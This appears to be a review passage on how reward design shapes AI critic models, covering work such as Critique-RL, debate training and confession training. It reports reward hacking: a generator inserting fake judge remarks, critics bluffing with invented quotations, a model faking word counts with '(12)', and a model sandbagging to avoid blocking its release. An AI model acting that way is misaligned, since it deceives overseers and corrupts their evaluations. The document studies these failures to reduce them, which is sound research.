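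When Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 33.6% of the time, compared with 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.2% for a small model trained for such comparisons. Right answers hardly ever came with flawed critiques in mathematics, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right answer. However, a critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from the human one, so these percentages probably include some valid critiques that made other points.

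Models trained only on their choices also wrote more generic critiques. Across one set of critiques, they used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for models that were also rewarded for matching human points. They more often used words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", while the other models more often used "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated". Generic wording is to be expected if the reward never depends on a critique's content, although a larger vocabulary doesn't prove that a critique is right.

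Wang and colleagues therefore combined the two rewards. The critic received 0 for the wrong choice, 1 for the right choice, and a bonus if it chose correctly and its critique also matched the human one. Results were worse when the critic could also get the bonus after a wrong choice. Most of the training data had no human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the critic changed. Without these updates, the second model's predictions became less accurate during training.

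The combined reward raised a small model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks slightly, from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The researchers report 64.8%, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%.) In a more practical test, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers using only the critiques. It solved 87.2% of programming problems with critiques from the model trained on the combined reward, and 82.3% with critiques from the one trained only on its choices.

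### Checking each key point

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replaced the comparison of whole critiques with a checklist. One model writes a list of key points that a good critique of the two answers should make, having learned to do so from human critiques. Another labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

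score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Misstating a point lowers the score more than leaving it out. Suppose the checklist has four points, and a critique has matched two, missed one and not yet addressed the last. Its score is 67% if it leaves the last point out, 86% if it gets the point right and 57% if it gets it wrong. In the earlier formula, g is 19 percentage points and c is 9.5, so an attempt raises the expected score if its chance of success is above one third. But a critique that hasn't matched any points scores 0 whether it leaves a point out or gets it wrong, so guessing can't lower its score.

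The formula also leaves out comments about anything that isn't on the checklist, so ten complaints about the title would not change the score. The trained critics' critiques were about as long as those of critics trained with other methods, so there is no sign that they padded them with such comments.

As in the earlier method, the critic gets the extra reward only if it chooses the right answer. If it chooses wrongly in every attempt at a question, it receives the checklist and the labels for one attempt and tries again, without being told which answer is better. If it then chooses correctly, training uses the new critique.

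Li and colleagues trained on 60,000 pairs of answers, 12,000 of which came with human critiques. A model based on Gemma 3 12B averaged 70.3% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% when they rewarded only the choice. When they removed the checklist score from the reward but kept the second attempts, the share of right choices with unreliable critiques was 25.8%, compared with 17.1% for the full method.

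This comparison is good evidence that rewarding the content of a critique improves that content, because little else changed. But the improved critiques still had little in common with human ones. On questions where all the models compared had chosen correctly, the F1 between the critic's points and the person's, as scored by GPT-5.5, was 19.4%, up from 15.0% without the checklist score.

### Rewarding repairs

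Training can also reward a critic based on the revised answer its critique leads to. A model, the actor, answers a question, the critic comments on the answer, and the actor revises it. If the question has a known answer, a program can score the revision without anyone judging the critique.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three rewards of this kind on school maths problems, using small Qwen2.5 models as both actor and critic:

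- **Final answer.** The critic earns 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- **Improvement.** It earns the score of the revised answer minus the score of the original. A repair is worth 1, a spoiled answer −1, and no change in correctness 0.
- **Correction.** It earns 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

None of these rewards produced a good critic. The final-answer and improvement rewards made critics too conservative, so the actor changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones but hardly got better at repairing wrong answers. The correction reward made critics too aggressive, so the actor repaired more wrong answers but kept spoiling correct ones.

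For example, suppose 70 of 100 original answers are right, and the actor keeps any answer the critic approves. If the critic rejected every answer, the actor would turn 20 of the 70 right answers into wrong ones and correct 10 of the 30 wrong ones.

| Critic's behaviour | Final-answer reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70 | 0 | 14 |
| Condemns everything | 60 | −10 | 20 |
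| Judges every answer correctly | 80 | 10 | 24 |

A critic that judged every answer correctly would do best under all three rewards. But one that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones does better under the final-answer and improvement rewards by approving every answer, and under the correction reward by calling every answer wrong. It can therefore increase its reward without learning to recognise errors.

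The final-answer and improvement rewards fail in the same way. The improvement reward subtracts the original answer's score, but the critic can't change that answer, so the subtraction doesn't affect which critique of it gets the highest reward.

Xi, Huang and colleagues traced the failures to the critic's judgement. With each of the three rewards, critics got better during training at judging either right answers or wrong ones, but worse at judging the other kind. The researchers suggest this happened because all three rewards depend on the actor's answers and none directly rewards correct judgement.

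### Rewarding judgement before repair

Their remedy has two stages. In stage one, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In stage two, the reward is

final-answer reward + 0.2 × judgement reward − penalty for drifting from the stage-one critic

If we leave out the penalty, the second-stage reward in the example above would be 84 for approving everything, 66 for condemning everything and 100 for judging every answer correctly. The advantage of judging correctly over approving everything grows from 10 points to 16.

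The researchers measured how often the revised answer was right, how much this improved on the original, and how often the critic judged the original correctly. They also counted how many wrong answers the revision repaired and how many right ones it spoiled, which are the same changes that matter in self-correction. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. CTRL is an earlier training method that rewards critics based only on the revised answer.

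| Test | Accuracy without a critic | Accuracy with CTRL | Accuracy with Critique-RL | Correct judgements, CTRL | Correct judgements, Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% | 71.4% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% | 83.4% | 90.4% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 71.7% | 78.1% |

The headline gain of 9.02 percentage points is the average improvement over using no critic. The gain over CTRL is about 3.9 points. On two other sets of problems that the critic hadn't trained on, the average gain over using no critic was 5.7 points.

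Some of the improvement from adding a critic may come just from giving the actor a second attempt. To check this, the researchers replaced critique and revision with three times as many independent attempts by the actor, then took the most common answer. Critique and revision used computing power more efficiently.

Separate tests on the 3-billion-parameter model suggest that rewarding judgement matters more than having two stages. On MATH, the full method reached 48.6%. Skipping stage one but keeping the judgement reward in stage two gave 47.6%. Keeping stage one but removing the judgement reward and the penalty from stage two gave 47.3%, and the critic judged correctly 77.7% of the time instead of 82.8%. Once the critic had learned to judge, switching between the three repair rewards in stage two changed the score on this test by less than one point.

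The judgement reward in Critique-RL depends only on the verdict, as did the original reward for DeepSeek's proof checker, so a critic that rejects a wrong solution for the wrong reason still gets the full judgement reward. The critics also had to judge each step, but the formula doesn't reward those judgements.

Stage two provides an indirect check, since a correct diagnosis should lead to more repairs than an invented one. The check is imperfect because an actor told only that its answer is wrong may solve the problem again and succeed. In one test, the researchers supplied the true verdict on each answer, so the critics only had to help with the repair. Critique-RL still did best, which suggests that its comments, not only its verdicts, were more useful. The researchers didn't test how often the critic named the real error.

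### Testing a critique before a judge

Many tasks have no known answer to score against. Debate training instead has a critic argue against a piece of work and a judge decide whether the work is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on difficult maths problems. They had the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

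One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to act as both a generator, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which attacked it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as the judge and then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The judge stayed fixed during training.

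Without a critic, the generator soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began inserting remarks written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing:

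| Training method | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers in place of a judge | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is only about two points, or 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Avoiding the later decline matters more in practice, because developers without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

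This success was in the solutions, while the critiques were more mixed in quality. The critic sometimes pointed out steps that the generator had really skipped or failed to justify. It also nitpicked the wording of the problems, for example over whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. Early in training it often acknowledged that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even though it was prompted to confirm correct solutions.

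The reward explains this change. Suppose a correct solution gets seven of the eight votes, so the critic earns 0.125. If a complaint about the wording wins it two more votes, the critic earns 0.375. An honest concession would probably lose the critic its one vote.

Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer reviews and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. Penalties for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

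A weaker judge made the critiques worse. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to under fifty words, the critic relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations, falsely claimed the generator had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals. Letting the generator reply to the critique made the judge more reliable and the solutions more accurate, although the replies also used capitals and accusations.

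Another experiment separated judging from persuading. Kenton and colleagues froze the generator's solutions and used the true answers to reward the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when it had to convince a weaker judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

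In ordinary debate, the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is right. Its reward therefore tracks real errors only to the extent that the judge can recognise false accusations.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the generator became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques. That experiment used a different model and easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training. Both experiments show that debate can improve the solutions without making the critic honest.

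### Rewarding a model for admitting its own faults

Admitting a fault can lower a model's reward for its work, which gives it another reason not to criticise that work honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this conflict. After the model answers, a further message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

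OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those in which it misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in 20% of the tests, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour.

One experiment trained a model to write sentences with an exact number of words, using a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write a number such as "(12)" after a sentence to suggest that it had the right length, so the judge missed more and more of the failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

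*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares expected rewards to explain why a model might cheat on a task and then confess honestly. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50% chance. The trick then has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a lie may also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But honesty has the higher expected reward there, because an honest admission is easy to support with evidence and the judge may accept it 90% of the time.

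The argument works best for faults that are easy to point out. Suppose a subtle fault is so hard to explain that the judge accepts 95% of confessions that admit it but 99% of those that leave it out. The model would then earn more reward by leaving it out. The fault in the word-count test is easy to point out, because anyone can count the words once the model has admitted that the number is wrong.

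The reward could also encourage hedging, because it includes a score for covering all the uncertainties. If it doesn't penalize idle doubts, a long list of them is the safest response, as it was for the critics rewarded for recall.

A later analysis by Barak and colleagues gives some evidence against this. They compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to admit that it had failed a specific objective and less likely to say it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved, so it didn't seem to produce many false confessions. They looked only for the misbehaviour that each test was designed to provoke, so the analysis can't show whether the confessions contained more trivial doubts.

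The results differed between tests. In one, the model had a reason to do badly on purpose, because a high score would stop its developers from releasing it. After training, fewer of its confessions counted as full admissions. In most of the confessions that fell short, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't clearly say that it had done so to avoid a high score, which was what made the fault serious.

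Nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Rewarding honesty can lead a model to report a flaw it knows about, but it doesn't help the model find one. Confessions also have a fixed format, so, as Barak and colleagues point out, a model might answer every question honestly and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can sometimes catch such problems, and in many of their tests it did better with the reasoning than with the confession.

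False confessions are a risk with some models. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about habits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to each of four habits on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. Some of these confessions may be true, since a model can invent citations without special training. None of the three models had OpenAI's confession training, so the result isn't evidence against that method, but it shows why tests of confessions should include cases where the model did nothing wrong.

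Even with separate rewards, training the confession can still affect the answer, because the same model learns both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains the honest reporter as a small set of additional weights that are switched off while the model does its ordinary work. Training these weights therefore can't affect the answers, however cautious or suspicious the reporter becomes.

### Which rewards favour real error-finding

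Training encourages critics to find real errors when the reward depends on the content of their comments and penalises wrong ones. Critics are encouraged to hedge if the reward depends only on coverage or only on the verdict, or if the judge can't tell a real objection from an invented one.

| What earns the reward | What critics learned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Covering a person's points | to write too many comments | observed by Wang and colleagues, without figures |
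| The right choice between two answers | often to choose correctly with a generic or flawed critique | measured in several models |
| The right choice and correct key points | to give better reasons for right choices | a direct comparison in EnGRICH |
| A better revised answer | to approve or condemn too freely | early experiments with Critique-RL |
| Correct judgement and a better revised answer | to judge more accurately and help with more repairs | direct comparisons in Critique-RL, on maths only |
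| Persuading a judge that the work is wrong | to find real gaps, but also to nitpick and bluff | Kenton and colleagues' reading of the debates |
| Honest admission of faults | to admit more of the faults it knew about | OpenAI's tests of its own model |

The best evidence comes from EnGRICH and Critique-RL, because both removed one part of the reward and measured what changed. EnGRICH measured agreement with human critiques, and Critique-RL measured verdicts and repairs. Neither planted flaws and counted how many the critic named. A critic could do well on either measure and still miss a decisive flaw if the human reviewer had also missed it, or if the actor happened to fix it by starting again.
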